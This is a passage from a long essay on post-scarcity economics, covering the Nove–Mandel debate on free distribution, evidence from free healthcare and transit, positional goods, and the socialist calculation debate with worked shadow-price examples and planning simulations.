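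Free distribution on this scale also weakens the incentive to work. If a country produces goods worth 100 and gives away 75, wages can buy only the remaining 25, so someone who quits a paid job loses a quarter of their consumption on average. That is welcome if machines do most of the work, but otherwise the country needs to give people some other reason to do their jobs.

### Nove's answers to Mandel

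Nove replied that free supply can replace the market only for public services and a few uniform goods such as water and electricity. One litre of water is much like another, but people want particular shoes. Mandel (1988) quotes the main points of this reply in *Myten om marknadssocialismen*, the Swedish translation of a rejoinder. In an earlier interview for a Swedish magazine, *Om socialismens ekonomiska praktik* (Stephanson 1985), Nove had argued that a plan has to lump different shoes together and so loses information about what individual people and firms wanted.

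Nove also answers that money is indispensable for measuring how strongly people need things. If two people both ask for a piano, a price shows which of them would give up more to have it.

Mandel has a decent reply about variety. Even with dozens of kinds of bread and hundreds of sock patterns, the total demand for bread and socks is predictable, and customers could order the kinds they prefer. His reply about money is that prices measure needs badly when some people are much richer than others. Builders put up second homes while other people have nowhere to live, and hardly anyone thinks the second home meets the greater need.

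That objection is strong against unequal incomes but weaker against money. If everyone had the same income, willingness to pay would be a much better guide to what people wanted. Mandel had already conceded in 1986 that money works well for choosing among inessential goods if incomes are fairly equal.

Nove and Mandel are closer than their tone suggests. Nove would already take health, education, public housing, urban transport, parks and several other services out of the profit system. Mandel calculates that adding basic food, clothing and culture would bring the total to between 70 and 80 per cent of civilian spending in most industrial countries. So they mainly disagree about food and clothes, and about whether the remaining market would eventually wither away. Mandel also accepts that total resources are always limited. His scheme for free city buses every three minutes, which would take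 2 or 3 per cent of a society's resources, still includes high parking charges to help keep people out of their cars.

### Three claims about abundance

People who talk about abundance may be making any of three claims, and Robbins's argument affects each of them differently.

The boldest claim is that there will be no trade-offs anywhere. Robbins's argument refutes it for any society whose members want more than they can have, including more land or more free time. Musk comes close to making it, and Andersson's reply about land in central Stockholm is enough to answer it. None of the socialists in this debate defend it, and neither does Bastani.

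The argument does not refute the more modest claim that some goods can be free to use. Some are free goods in the economist's sense, such as air and surplus solar power at noon. Others, such as Scottish water, have a real cost, but it makes sense not to charge users because charging would cost more than the waste it would prevent. Either kind can stop being free if demand rises.

Robbins's argument does not refute the claim that matters most to poor people, which is that everyone's needs can be met without work. This holds whether the claim means that nobody has to earn a living or that nobody has to work at all. Pensions already let millions of people live without earning, and taxpayers bear the cost. If machines did all the work, land and energy would still have to be divided between feeding people and everything else the machines' owners wanted, but feeding people could come first.

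### Settling trade-offs without money

The objection to a moneyless economy needs more than Robbins provides at its fifth step, from trade-offs to money. Robbins calls exchange a "technical incident" that is subsidiary to scarcity. People living alone face scarcity without buying anything, as would the executive of a communist society. If scarcity can exist without exchange, it can't prove that exchange is necessary.

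Mandel describes how a community might handle a trade-off by voting. A million people work out that twenty hours a week each will cover their basic needs. They vote to work only five more hours for extras, knowing that some wants will go unmet. The opportunity cost of the extras is five hours of leisure, which people weigh without using a price.

Real societies already allocate some very scarce goods without selling them. Nearly every country forbids the sale of kidneys, and doctors allocate donated ones by medical need, matching and waiting time. Patients die for lack of a kidney, so the trade-off is severe. However, hospitals still pay surgeons and buy equipment with money, so the example is good evidence that one good can be shared out this way but poor evidence about running an economy.

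Nove understood that a society can handle trade-offs in more than one way. In the interview with Stephanson, Nove says that without abundance people must either buy and sell or put up with rationing. Even a commune of a hundred people that shared everything, from books to eggs, would need some goods from outside, and it could buy them or wait for an authority to allot them. Nove prefers buying because it leaves the commune free to choose and because people dislike coupons. These are good reasons, but they concern freedom and convenience, and a society that disliked markets more than coupons could choose rationing.

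Robbins's further reason for doubt is that without prices, planners have to rely on their own valuations instead of those of consumers and producers, as the head of a self-sufficient estate does. He took this from Mises, whose calculation problem is a claim about what planners can work out, which can be tested with theory and computer simulation.

In *Market Socialism or Socialization of the Market*, Elson agrees with Nove that a socialist economy can't do without prices, and with Mandel that there is an alternative to both the market and bureaucratic planning. She would keep buying and selling but bring price-setting under social control. She also criticises most writers on the subject for neglecting households, where people do a great deal of essential work without pay.

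### What remains to be measured

Robbins's argument also doesn't establish how large an opportunity cost is, and new technology can raise or lower it. Suppose a hectare grows $800 worth of wheat a year, and a solar company offers $2,000 a year to rent it. The wheat takes no more land than before, but society now gives up something worth at least $2,000 to grow it. Machines that make land more productive in other uses can therefore raise the opportunity cost of wheat, but they could also make society so much richer that the increase would hardly matter. Determining which effect is larger in a given country requires figures for land, energy and output.

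The opportunity cost argument can't establish how much people want. The Mises Institute's essay depends on wants that grow along with the means of satisfying them, while Mandel expects demand for one basic good after another to level off. Nove accepted that this could happen for particular products but doubted that it would happen for everything. Their disagreement is about how people behave, and household spending records can help settle it.

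## Evidence on what people want once basic needs are met

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes forecast that, without major wars or a large rise in population, people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off a century later. They could then share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He expected most people to still want a little work, because they would be discontented without any.

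Keynes's forecast depends on a distinction between two kinds of need. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only if meeting those needs puts them above their neighbours. Keynes thought rich countries could soon meet the absolute needs, after which people would prefer to spend their energy on non-economic purposes. He admitted that relative needs might have no limit, because "the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

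### Incomes and working hours since 1930

As Keynes predicted, average income in the United States and western Europe is now roughly four to eight times what it was in 1930, after growth of about 1.5 to 2.2 per cent a year.

Working hours have fallen much less than Keynes expected. The average worker in a rich country worked 2,700 to 3,500 hours a year in the late nineteenth century and works 1,300 to 1,800 now, according to Our World in Data (2024). The fifteen-hour week he predicted for 2030 would come to 780 hours a year. A full-time worker did roughly 2,200 hours around 1930, so between a quarter and two-thirds of the predicted fall has happened, with about four years left. This overstates the fall a little, because Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025) combines pre-war figures for full-time production workers with figures from 1950 onwards for everyone who has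 a job, including part-timers.

If a worker's income has risen fivefold since 1930 while hours have fallen by a third, an hour of work now earns 7.5 times as much. Someone content with a 1930 income could then earn it in under six hours a week, but hardly anyone works so little.

People's wants seem to keep growing, but working hours depend on other things too. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, attributes long hours mainly to inequality, because the typical family's income has risen much more slowly than the average. People who would accept a lower standard of living in exchange for shorter hours may also have little choice, since most employers offer only full-time jobs and few landlords offer flats of 1930 quality at 1930 rents. Americans work about 1,800 hours a year and Germans about 1,300, although they produce similar amounts per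 hour. It seems unlikely that different wants explain the whole gap, and labour laws, unions and taxes probably explain part of it.

People have also taken much of the leisure Keynes expected as longer schooling and retirement. Someone who works 1,500 hours a year for 42 years and lives to 82 averages about fifteen hours a week over a lifetime. Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week was for people of working age, so it was still wrong, but the lifetime average shows that people took a good part of their gains as free time.

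### Free medical care

Working hours are a rough guide to how much people want in total. Mandel's claim is that demand for particular goods levels off, and the most direct test is to make a good free and see how much of it people take.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran an experiment on medical insurance between 1974 and the early 1980s. It insured about 5,800 people in 2,000 households for three to five years and randomly assigned the households to different plans. Some paid nothing for care, while others paid 25, 50 or 95 per cent of their bills, up to a yearly limit that depended on their income.

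People used more medical care when it was free, but not an unlimited amount. Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2012), in *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*, reanalysed the data and found that people on the 95 per cent plan spent 39 per cent ($845) less a year than those with free care. Free care raised annual spending by nearly two-thirds, from about $1,320 to $2,170 per person in 2011 dollars. Brook, Keeler and colleagues (2006), in *The Health Insurance Experiment*, put the difference between the plans at about 30 per cent, which would mean free care raised spending by a little over two-fifths. Hospital spending changed least, presumably because few people want an operation merely because it is free.

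Charging for care reduced the use of both effective and less effective treatment. Among adults, 28 per cent of those with free care and 19 per cent of those who paid sought treatment for acute conditions that doctors can treat very effectively. For conditions where treatment rarely helps, the figures were 11 and 7 per cent. Paying did not worsen most people's health. But the poorest patients with high blood pressure controlled it better when care was free, and Brook and colleagues projected that this would cut deaths among people with the condition by about 10 per cent.

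The formula used to estimate the waste from free water at £5 a year gives about $420 per person for free care. This is probably too high, because the formula values care at what patients would pay for it, and patients who had to pay also skipped treatment that works.

The experiment somewhat understates the effect of price, because about a third of the people who had to pay reached their yearly spending limit, after which their care was free. It also enrolled too few families to fill doctors' schedules, whereas free care for a whole country could cause queues.

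Demand for free care also grows over time. Brook and colleagues point out that charging patients reduces their visits but has little effect on the cost of treating them, and many people think this cost is the main reason health spending rises. A country can afford free care this year and still face a larger bill in ten years, because more treatments will be available.

### Free public transport

Cities that abolish fares see a similar pattern, with ridership typically rising by 20 to 60 per cent, according to the National Academies' *Fare-Free Transit Evaluation Framework* (2023), an American review. Ridership rose by 71 per cent on Oklahoma City's streetcar during a fare-free trial (Roman, 2026, *OKC Streetcar Makes Zero-Fare Service Permanent*) and by 35 per cent on Ho Chi Minh City's buses (Wolmar, 2026, *Are free fares a good idea?*). In the French town of Aubagne, where few people had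 used the buses, passenger numbers rose by 138 per cent in two years, according to The Irish Times (2023).

These comparisons can mislead because cities that scrap fares often improve the service at the same time. Two randomised trials avoid this problem. In *The impact of fare-free public transport on travel behavior*, Bull, Muñoz and Silva (2019) gave 106 workers in Santiago, Chile, two weeks of free travel and compared them with 101 who had no pass. The pass-holders made 21 per cent more off-peak trips, or about three extra trips each, mostly for errands and leisure. They didn't travel more at rush hour, and they drove as much as before. Chizeck (2025) tested free and half-price fares in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and found that neither made people travel more often overall. But free fares made unemployed people 3.5 percentage points more likely to have a job.

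Even when travel is free, people will only travel so much, because a bus ride still takes time. Bull and colleagues note that this time can easily be worth more to the passenger than the fare was.

Free public transport is harder to finance. The Belgian town of Hasselt abolished bus fares in 1997, and ridership rose tenfold, but half of the new passengers had previously walked or cycled, according to Cities Today. Annual running costs quadrupled to €3.5 million in seven years. The town brought fares back for most adults after 16 years, which The Economist's *Free public transport in Estonia* attributes to the soaring cost. Aubagne had less revenue to lose, since fares had covered under 9 per cent of its bus budget. London's fares, by contrast, bring in about £3.5 billion a year.

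Bull and colleagues estimate that making public transport free in Santiago would cost $91 million a year for the extra passengers but save $124 million in fare collection. As with Scottish water, the saving exceeds the cost of the extra use. But the government would also have to replace $941 million in fares with taxes, which they estimate would cause about $141 million in economic harm. The benefits would exceed the costs only if more frequent service also cut off-peak waits by about three minutes.

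Studies of medical care and bus rides provide limited evidence about demand for bread or shoes, which people can store or resell. Bull and colleagues also cite an experiment in which far more people chose the cheaper of two products when its price fell to zero, even though the price difference stayed the same. They didn't expect this effect in transport, because travelling takes time and effort, but it might well appear in a shop where everything is free.

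### What richer households buy

If demand for each basic good levels off, people will put extra income toward other things. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now, although Americans eat at least as much. Machines made food cheap, but people could eat only so much, so spending and workers moved first to factory goods and then to services.

Economists separate two causes of shifts between farming, manufacturing and services. The price effect is the change in spending when one good becomes cheaper compared with others. The income effect is the change when people become richer and want a different mix of things. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), whose study Alex Imas summarises in *What will be scarce?*, estimate that income effects explain over 75 per cent of these shifts.

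Household surveys show that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, with wider gaps for restaurants, entertainment and education. The richer households contain about twice as many people, so the difference per person is smaller. Using detailed data on household purchases, Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger share of their budget on labour-intensive goods and services. Economic growth should therefore raise the demand for workers, although Hubmer also found that new technology has had the opposite effect.

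### Imas's relational sector

Imas expects AI to continue this movement. As machines make standard goods cheap, people will spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where customers are paying partly for the involvement of a particular human. His examples include teachers, nurses, therapists, personal chefs, tailors and live performers. Starbucks recently found that automating its cafés had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas and asking them to write notes on cups.

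Such services also become more expensive compared with everything else, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a worker can make ten shirts or give ten haircuts in a day, so a haircut costs as much as a shirt. If machines let a worker make 100 shirts a day, a haircut will cost as much as ten shirts, because otherwise barbers would leave to make shirts. People can then afford more of everything, and if they still buy haircuts, a growing share of their spending goes to barbers.

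This argument needs a reason why people would insist on a human when a machine could do the job. Imas's answer is that people want what others can't have. In experiments by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some others, chosen at random, would be barred from getting it. Because participants were anonymous and the exclusion was random, they weren't showing off or treating scarcity as a sign of quality. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2024), Imas and Madarász also found that barring random people from an auction made the remaining bidders offer much more.

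This gives sellers a reason to keep goods scarce. Suppose ten people would each pay $5 for a mug, or $10 if they knew that half the group couldn't have one. The seller earns $50 either way but makes only five mugs in the second case. Even if the mugs cost nothing to make, the seller would have no reason to supply all ten.

In a further experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints that the experimenters described as made with more or less AI involvement. They valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, and an AI-made print 21 per cent more. Imas concludes that people don't quite believe something a machine made is unique.

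The experiments are good evidence that people value exclusivity, but they do not come close to showing that most people will find jobs in the relational sector. Art is probably the trade where buyers care most about who made the work. A patient might prefer a human nurse for a different reason, such as wanting company.

Imas acknowledges that workers' share of total income may still fall, and that land, energy and computing power may absorb a lot of what people spend. The argument works best for rich countries, and Imas is more worried about poorer ones that depend on exporting standard goods. Even a tailor whose customers value having a person do the work may be employed by a company that takes most of the profit.

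In a comment on the essay, Philip Trammell raised the strong objection that what billionaires buy today may be a poor guide to what everyone will buy after another long period of invention. The rich have bought more human services than the poor since the Dark Ages, yet people today, who are vastly richer than people were then, spend almost nothing on human performers. Inventors kept coming up with new things to buy, such as recorded music. Imas answers that earlier households bought machine-made shirts because they were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods, and that richer households may choose differently.

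Nearly 50 million Americans work in care, education, hospitality and similar services. Most of them have those jobs because machines can't yet do the work, and nobody knows how many would keep their jobs if customers could choose a good machine instead.

### Positional goods

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on other people not having them. Some are physically limited, like a flat in the middle of a capital city, and others are limited by definition, like being top of the class. If everyone tries harder to get these goods, nobody gains an advantage.

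Suppose central Stockholm has 1,000 flats overlooking the water, and 50,000 households would like one. If every household's income rises tenfold, the same 1,000 households will probably get the flats, at about ten times the price. Robots could build good homes elsewhere for the other 49,000, but not with the same view. As other goods become cheaper, people have more money left to bid for things that nobody can make more of, so spending on these positional goods tends to grow.

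Stockholm already allots many rent-controlled flats through a public queue instead, and people often wait well over ten years for one in the centre.

People sometimes compete for position for practical reasons rather than out of vanity. If the best schools are in the most expensive districts, parents may stretch their budget for a house there to keep their children from falling behind. Hirsch's argument partly explains why the short working week Keynes predicted never arrived, since a family can get ahead of others by working longer hours, even though not all families can do so at once.

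### Paid work when goods cost nothing

Alfano and Maffettone (2025) argue in *A world without work?* that the desire for status would create paid work even in a world of complete abundance. They imagine that everyone owns a machine that can produce any good or service at no cost. Designer shoes would stop impressing anybody, because anyone could have a perfect copy. People would still want to show their rank, so they would look for something that remained scarce. Human time would be scarce, since nobody has more than 24 hours a day, so people would want things that others had spent time making.

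To get someone else's time, you would have to give something in return, and your own time would be the main thing you had to give. A singer might want to hire a gardener who doesn't care for music, so people would need money to trade through third parties. Alfano and Maffettone conclude that paid work and money would survive. Restrepo's cap on wages, the cost of the compute that could replace the worker, would not apply to this work because a machine could not substitute for the human time that customers wanted.

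Alfano and Maffettone's example of a shirt company weakens their argument somewhat. The company sells embroidered initials on machine-made shirts, which make the shirts look handmade. If a machine can copy the marks of human work, a handmade shirt will impress people only if they can verify where it came from. Alfano and Maffettone accept that their argument would fail if the machine could copy human beings.

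People can also compete for status without buying anything. Chess players have ratings, gardeners win prizes at village shows, and aristocrats once showed their rank by visibly not working. Alfano and Maffettone assume that people will still display status largely through consumption, which is plausible given the last century but not certain.

The argument also leaves open how much paid work there would be. If the average person bought five hours of other people's time each week, the average working week would be about five hours, which is closer to Keynes's forecast than to the hours of a modern job.

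This work would not be wage labour, because nobody would need the pay to live. Everyone would have a machine that supplied food and shelter. Alfano and Maffettone compare the machine to a generous basic income that lets workers turn down bad jobs. If they are right, complete abundance would end wage labour but leave money in use.

### Whether competition for status affects subsistence

Most of this evidence is compatible with ending poverty, since someone can be outbid for a Van Gogh and still have enough to eat. Some wants with no obvious limit also use few resources or can't be bought at all. Ed Cornforth, interviewed in *Exploring Post-Scarcity* from the British economic research institute NIESR, expects people to move on from food and safety to friendship and a sense of achievement, and points out that paying for friends undermines what friendship is.

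The two kinds of want conflict when they draw on the same resource. For example, a town of 1,000 people with 1,100 rooms could give everyone a room and have 100 to spare. But if the ten richest people each want 20 rooms and can outbid the rest, they take 200, and the other 990 people have to share 900. If the town first guaranteed everyone a room and auctioned only the spare ones, the rich could compete for those without depriving anyone else of a room. Abundance alone doesn't produce that rule, and the people who would lose rooms under it have the most money to oppose it.

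Human care could cause a similar conflict. Nurses and teachers belong to Imas's relational sector, but schools and hospitals are also part of a decent life. If the rich hire more private tutors and nurses, other people may have to make do with machines, which might be fine for arithmetic lessons but much less suitable for care of the dying.

The line between absolute and relative needs also moves. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues include a phone in their estimate of the energy needed for a decent life, and few people in 1930 would have called that a necessity. The cost of subsistence will therefore probably rise as society gets richer, though perhaps more slowly than income.

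The desire for status could also affect whether people's basic needs are met, through politics. Imas and Madarász argue that a preference for exclusion can help explain opposition to redistribution, since people who enjoy having what others lack lose something when everyone gets it. Their experiments used small consumer purchases, and wanting an exclusive product is very different from wanting a neighbour to go hungry. Still, voters could resent a policy that narrows the gap between them and poorer people without wanting anyone to go hungry.

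## Theory and computer tests of planning without money

People keep finding new things to want as they get richer, so even a very rich society has to decide what to make and how. Market economies rely heavily on prices for this. In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued for a century about whether planners could manage without prices, and AI has recently revived the argument.

### Neurath's planning in kind and Mises's reply

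According to *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), the Austrian economist and philosopher Otto Neurath ran the central planning office in Munich in 1918 and 1919. Governments had directed much of their economies during the First World War, and Neurath thought a peacetime economy could work in a similar way. Planners would use calculation in kind, planning in physical quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours instead of money.

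*Rationality and Distribution in the Socialist Economy* (Dapprich, 2020), a doctoral thesis that defends planning, discusses Neurath's example of whether a country should burn its coal now or leave some in the ground so that later generations don't freeze. People who aren't born yet can't bid for coal, so today's price is a poor guide. Neurath thought people had to compare the two futures directly and make a judgement.

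Ludwig von Mises, a leading member of the pro-market Austrian school of economics, replied in 1920. He assumed that the planners meant well and already had a list of the consumer goods people needed. He argued that they still wouldn't know the best way to make them. Suppose they want to build a railway past a mountain. A tunnel takes more labour and explosives, while the route round the mountain takes more steel and, every year, more coal. A market firm can add up the cost of each route in money, but the planners have two lists of different things and no common unit for comparing them.

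Boettke and colleagues set out the argument in three steps:

1. If nobody can privately own mines, factories and machines, nobody can buy or sell them.
2. If nobody buys or sells them, they have no prices that reflect how scarce they are.
3. Without such prices, planners can't work out which method costs society least.

Some socialists proposed counting hours of labour instead of money. Mises objected that this leaves out scarce natural resources. Two methods that take the same number of hours look equally good, even if one burns twice as much coal.

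Mises was concerned with prices for the means of production. He accepted that people in a socialist state could trade consumer goods, and even use money to do it. His argument therefore also applies to an economy where people buy consumer goods with money but there is no market for steel.

### Lange's trial-and-error prices

The Italian economist Enrico Barone showed in 1908 that planners could, in principle, find an efficient plan by solving a large set of equations. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to find one without solving them. A state board would announce a price for each input, and the managers of state-owned factories would choose the cheapest method at those prices. The board would then adjust prices according to stocks, for example raising the price of steel if stocks ran down and lowering it if they piled up.

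This answers the second step of Mises's argument well, because it shows that inputs can have useful prices without private owners. It is less helpful to people who want to abolish money, since Lange's workers would still earn wages and spend them in shops. Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

### Hayek on scattered knowledge

Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, thought that Barone and Lange had missed the real difficulty. In a 1945 essay he argued that finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if planners knew every resource, method and preference, but nobody does. The knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes daily, and many of them couldn't put what they know into words. A shipper, for example, earns a living by knowing which vessels are about to sail half empty.

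Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin goes up and factories around the world use less of it, although most of their managers have never heard of the mine. Firms can also save money by finding a substitute, so they have a reason to look for one.

Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* gives an everyday example of what a planner could miss. A planner might know how much money Sarah has and that she needs a car to get to work, but probably wouldn't know that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount.

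Hayek's argument is strongest against a plan that headquarters draws up once a year, and weaker when it concerns facts that computers already record, such as how many tins of soup a shop sold this morning.

### A plan worked by hand

In the late 1930s a Soviet plywood trust asked the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to divide different kinds of wood among its machines. He developed an early version of linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when resources are limited. The method also gives each resource a shadow price, the amount by which the best possible result would improve with one more unit of that resource.

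Suppose a planner has 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity and 80 robot-hours, and can make clothing or furniture:

| | Electricity | Robot-hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lot of clothing | 2 MWh | 1 | 3 points |
| One lot of furniture | 1 MWh | 2 | 4 points |

If *c* is the number of lots of clothing and *f* the number of lots of furniture, the planner wants to make 3*c* + 4*f* as large as possible, within these limits:

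- electricity: 2*c* + *f* ≤ 100
- robot-hours: *c* + 2*f* ≤ 80

If the planner makes only clothing, the electricity runs out after 50 lots, which are worth 150 points. If the planner makes only furniture, the robot-hours run out after 40 lots, worth 160. The best plan is 40 lots of clothing and 20 of furniture, which uses up both resources and is worth 200.

With one more MWh, the best plan would be 40⅔ lots of clothing and 19⅔ of furniture, worth 200⅔ points. The shadow price of a MWh is therefore ⅔ of a point. The same calculation gives a shadow price of 1⅔ points for a robot-hour.

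These numbers measure opportunity cost. The resources in a lot of clothing are worth 2 × ⅔ + 5/3 = 3 points, and those in a lot of furniture are worth ⅔ + 2 × 5/3 = 4. Each good is worth exactly as much as the best alternative use of the resources that went into it. The planner has calculated these values without money or trade.

Shadow prices also let the planner compare production methods, which Mises thought impossible. Suppose an engineer finds a way to make a lot of clothing with 3 MWh and half a robot-hour. At the shadow prices, those inputs are worth about 2.8 points, compared with 3 for the current method, so the planner should adopt the new one. The best plan would then be about 22 lots of clothing and 35 of furniture, worth nearly 204 points. A method that takes 1 MWh and one and a half robot-hours would use inputs worth about 3.2 points, so the planner should reject it, even though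 it halves electricity use.

Lange's board could find the same prices by trial and error. If it started by charging 1 point per unit of each resource, furniture would cost 3 points to make and be worth 4. Managers would make more furniture and run short of robots, so the board would raise the price of a robot-hour and lower the price of electricity.

### Free electricity and unlimited robots

Now suppose that electricity becomes unlimited, as advocates of post-scarcity hope. Only robot-hours are scarce, and clothing earns 3 points per robot-hour while furniture earns 2, so the planner makes 80 lots of clothing, worth 240 points. The shadow price of electricity falls to 0, but that of a robot-hour rises from 5/3 to 3. Ending the scarcity of electricity has made the scarcity of robot-hours worse, although society is better off overall. The planner has no use for more than 160 MWh of electricity.

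If robots became unlimited instead and electricity stayed at 100 MWh, the planner would make 100 lots of furniture, worth 400 points. The shadow price of a MWh would rise sixfold, from ⅔ to 4.

Both shadow prices fall to 0 only if people want less than the resources can provide. If ten lots of each good were enough for everyone, the planner would need only 30 MWh and 30 robot-hours, and there would be abundance in Nove's sense.

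### Where the values come from

The values of 3 and 4 reflect how much people want shirts and furniture, which engineers can't measure the way they measure the electricity needed to make a shirt. The planner has to get these values from another source, and changing them can change the shadow prices and the plan. If furniture were worth 5 points instead of 4, the best plan would stay the same, but a robot-hour's shadow price would rise to 7/3 and a MWh's would fall to 1/3. If furniture were worth 7 points, the planner would make only furniture.

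Fixed values are also unrealistic. The example gives the eightieth lot of clothing the same value as the first, so when electricity is unlimited, the planner makes 80 lots of clothing and no furniture. People with plenty of clothes and no furniture would value furniture more than another lot of clothing.

Kantorovich avoided this by having planners fix the proportions of goods. If people need as many lots of clothing as of furniture, the planner can make 26⅔ of each. That takes all 80 robot-hours but only 80 MWh, so electricity has a shadow price of 0 even though its supply is unchanged. As Robbins argued, scarcity depends on what people want.

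But someone still has to choose the proportions. For big questions, such as Neurath's question about coal, Dapprich suggests calculating several plans and letting people compare them. If the planner in the example burned less coal and had only 70 MWh, the best plan would be 20 lots of clothing and 30 of furniture. Voters could then decide whether they would rather save the coal, and have 20 fewer lots of clothing and 10 more of furniture, or keep the original plan.

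Voting won't work for decisions as detailed as how many shoes to make in each size. If planners ask people what they want without making them give anything up, people may ask for far too much. Most recent proposals therefore give each person a limited budget of tokens to spend.

### Dapprich's simulation with consumer feedback

Unlike money, Dapprich's tokens don't circulate. The shop cancels each token when someone spends it. The system uses two feedback loops, adapted from a 1993 proposal by Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell. Shops raise or lower each good's token price until supply matches demand. Planners then compare that price with the good's opportunity cost. If beer and lemonade both sell for 1 token, but beer has an opportunity cost of 1.1 and lemonade 0.9, the next plan would include less beer and more lemonade.

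Dapprich tested this in a simulated economy with 1,000 consumers, who each received 100 tokens per plan to spend on two goods, A and B. Both goods needed the same total labour, including the labour to generate electricity, but A needed twice as much electricity, and all electricity came from coal. Each plan lasted 30 days, and shops changed their prices daily. Dapprich ran the economy for 20 plans, with and without a cap on emissions, and compared the results with a version that measured cost in labour hours.

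Without the cap, both goods had an opportunity cost of about 19 tokens. With the cap, A's cost rose to about 30 and B's fell to 15, so planners shifted production towards B. The version that counted labour hours still gave the two goods equal costs, so it made less of both, about 2,000 of each instead of 2,500.

In another run, Dapprich added a way of making B that used no electricity but a lot of labour. In the version that counted labour hours, B now had a higher value than A, so production shifted towards A, which caused more pollution. This result supports Mises's objection to counting hours, although Dapprich set out to refute Mises. When both goods had a labour-intensive alternative, the two versions produced almost the same results.

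The simulation shows that the feedback loops can work, but under very easy conditions. The planner knew every production method, the methods and machines never changed, and nobody invented anything or lied to the planner. The simulated consumers picked goods at random according to fixed tastes.

Dapprich also measured how long the calculation takes as an economy grows. The time rose roughly as the number of products to the power of 3.3, so doubling the number of products multiplied the time by about ten. Nove had cited a Soviet estimate that a detailed national plan could take millions of years, but Cockshott has projected that a supercomputer using a faster method could plan an economy with 200 million products in 22 minutes.

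Dapprich's method repeats the calculation for every consumer good to find its opportunity cost. If each calculation took 22 minutes, one machine would need more than 8,000 years for 200 million goods. Dapprich suggests calculating shadow prices only for a few key inputs, such as labour, energy and land, and adding up what goes into each good, as the planner did for clothing. Computing power therefore seems unlikely to be the main obstacle.

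### Samothrakis's daily plan for necessities

A planner could also supply only necessities and leave everything else to the market. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, proposes a system that would recalculate its plan every night. Each person would have one of a few hundred consumption profiles, such as a particular weekly basket of food, and factories would report how much of each input they need.

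The planner then has to work out total output, including what factories themselves use. If a power station uses a tenth of its own electricity, it has to generate 100 units to deliver 90. With thousands of products that go into making each other, the planner has to solve a large set of equations.

Samothrakis solved a planning problem for up to 50,000 industrial goods, 5,000 consumer goods and 200 profiles, with each good needing up to 2,000 others. Each calculation took less than 20 seconds on a single desktop processor. The data were made up, and the timed tests had only one recipe for each good and no limits on resources. The tests therefore show that a computer can quickly work out how much of each good to make, but they don't address Mises's question about which method to use.

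Samothrakis also simulated a village of 1,300 people that made two consumer goods and one tool, and started with too little of everything. Success was measured by how well the village met its worst-met need. Villages that put more of their output into tools did better over time. When Samothrakis made some of the stock vanish at random, villages that invested too little collapsed and never recovered. The villagers faced a trade-off between consuming now and consuming later, and the plan couldn't determine how much hunger they should accept this year.

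This design is the most useful of the three for judging whether everyone could have subsistence without earning it. Samothrakis argues that most people share the same top priorities, such as food, shelter and electricity, so planners can forecast demand for these reasonably well. Scarce goods would stay on the market, so the plan could cover bread and electricity but probably not housing in a big city.

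### A planner against two simulated markets

Neither of the previous two simulations includes a market for comparison. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a central planner with two decentralised markets. Each simulated economy had 150 industries, 140 firms and ten regions. The planner used imperfect demand data to calculate how much each industry should make. In the first market, firms adjusted output and prices over ten rounds. The second had steadier prices and larger reserves.

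Fernández Salguero scored each system on eleven kinds of harm, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and corruption, so lower scores are better. The planner had the lowest score in all 15 economies. In the ten main ones, it averaged 0.10, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the market with reserves. The other five gave almost the same result. In a simulated fuel shortage, 8 per cent of demand for essentials went unmet under the planner, compared with 78 per cent in the ordinary market.

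Most of the paper then explains why these results don't show that planning is better. Fernández Salguero assigned firms to industries at random, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 industries had no firm, and no new firm could enter. An economy missing that many industries will do badly with or without prices.

The planner had other advantages. It had data on which industries supplied which, and a rule to meet at least 94 per cent of demand for essentials where capacity allowed. The markets had no such rule, although real governments often ration food or release fuel reserves in an emergency. The test fixed the planner's score for violations of people's rights at zero. Goods that factories would have used up as inputs also counted as if they had reached consumers.

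In a further test, people exaggerated their needs by between 15 and 140 per cent. An audit caught 91 per cent of them, and on average they ended up worse off than if they had told the truth. But Fernández Salguero chose the penalties and gave the auditor a fairly accurate signal of what each person needed, which a real planner might not have.

Despite its title, the study didn't simulate polycentric planning, in which many partly independent bodies, such as regions and industry councils, make plans together. Fernández Salguero says a future version should. The study offers a useful design for a fairer test but almost no evidence about which system would work better in practice.

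### The dispute over AI

*Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (Conversable Economist, 2023) notes that socialists have argued since the 1930s that better computers would make planning feasible. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that no amount of computing can replace the discoveries that firms make by competing. A chair can be made in many workable ways, and they think only competition shows which are worth using. Boettke and colleagues conclude that the problem remains insoluble even with AI.

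Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reply that planners can enter many methods of making each good into a linear program, which selects the ones worth using. If the calculation takes only minutes, planners can redo it every day as conditions change.

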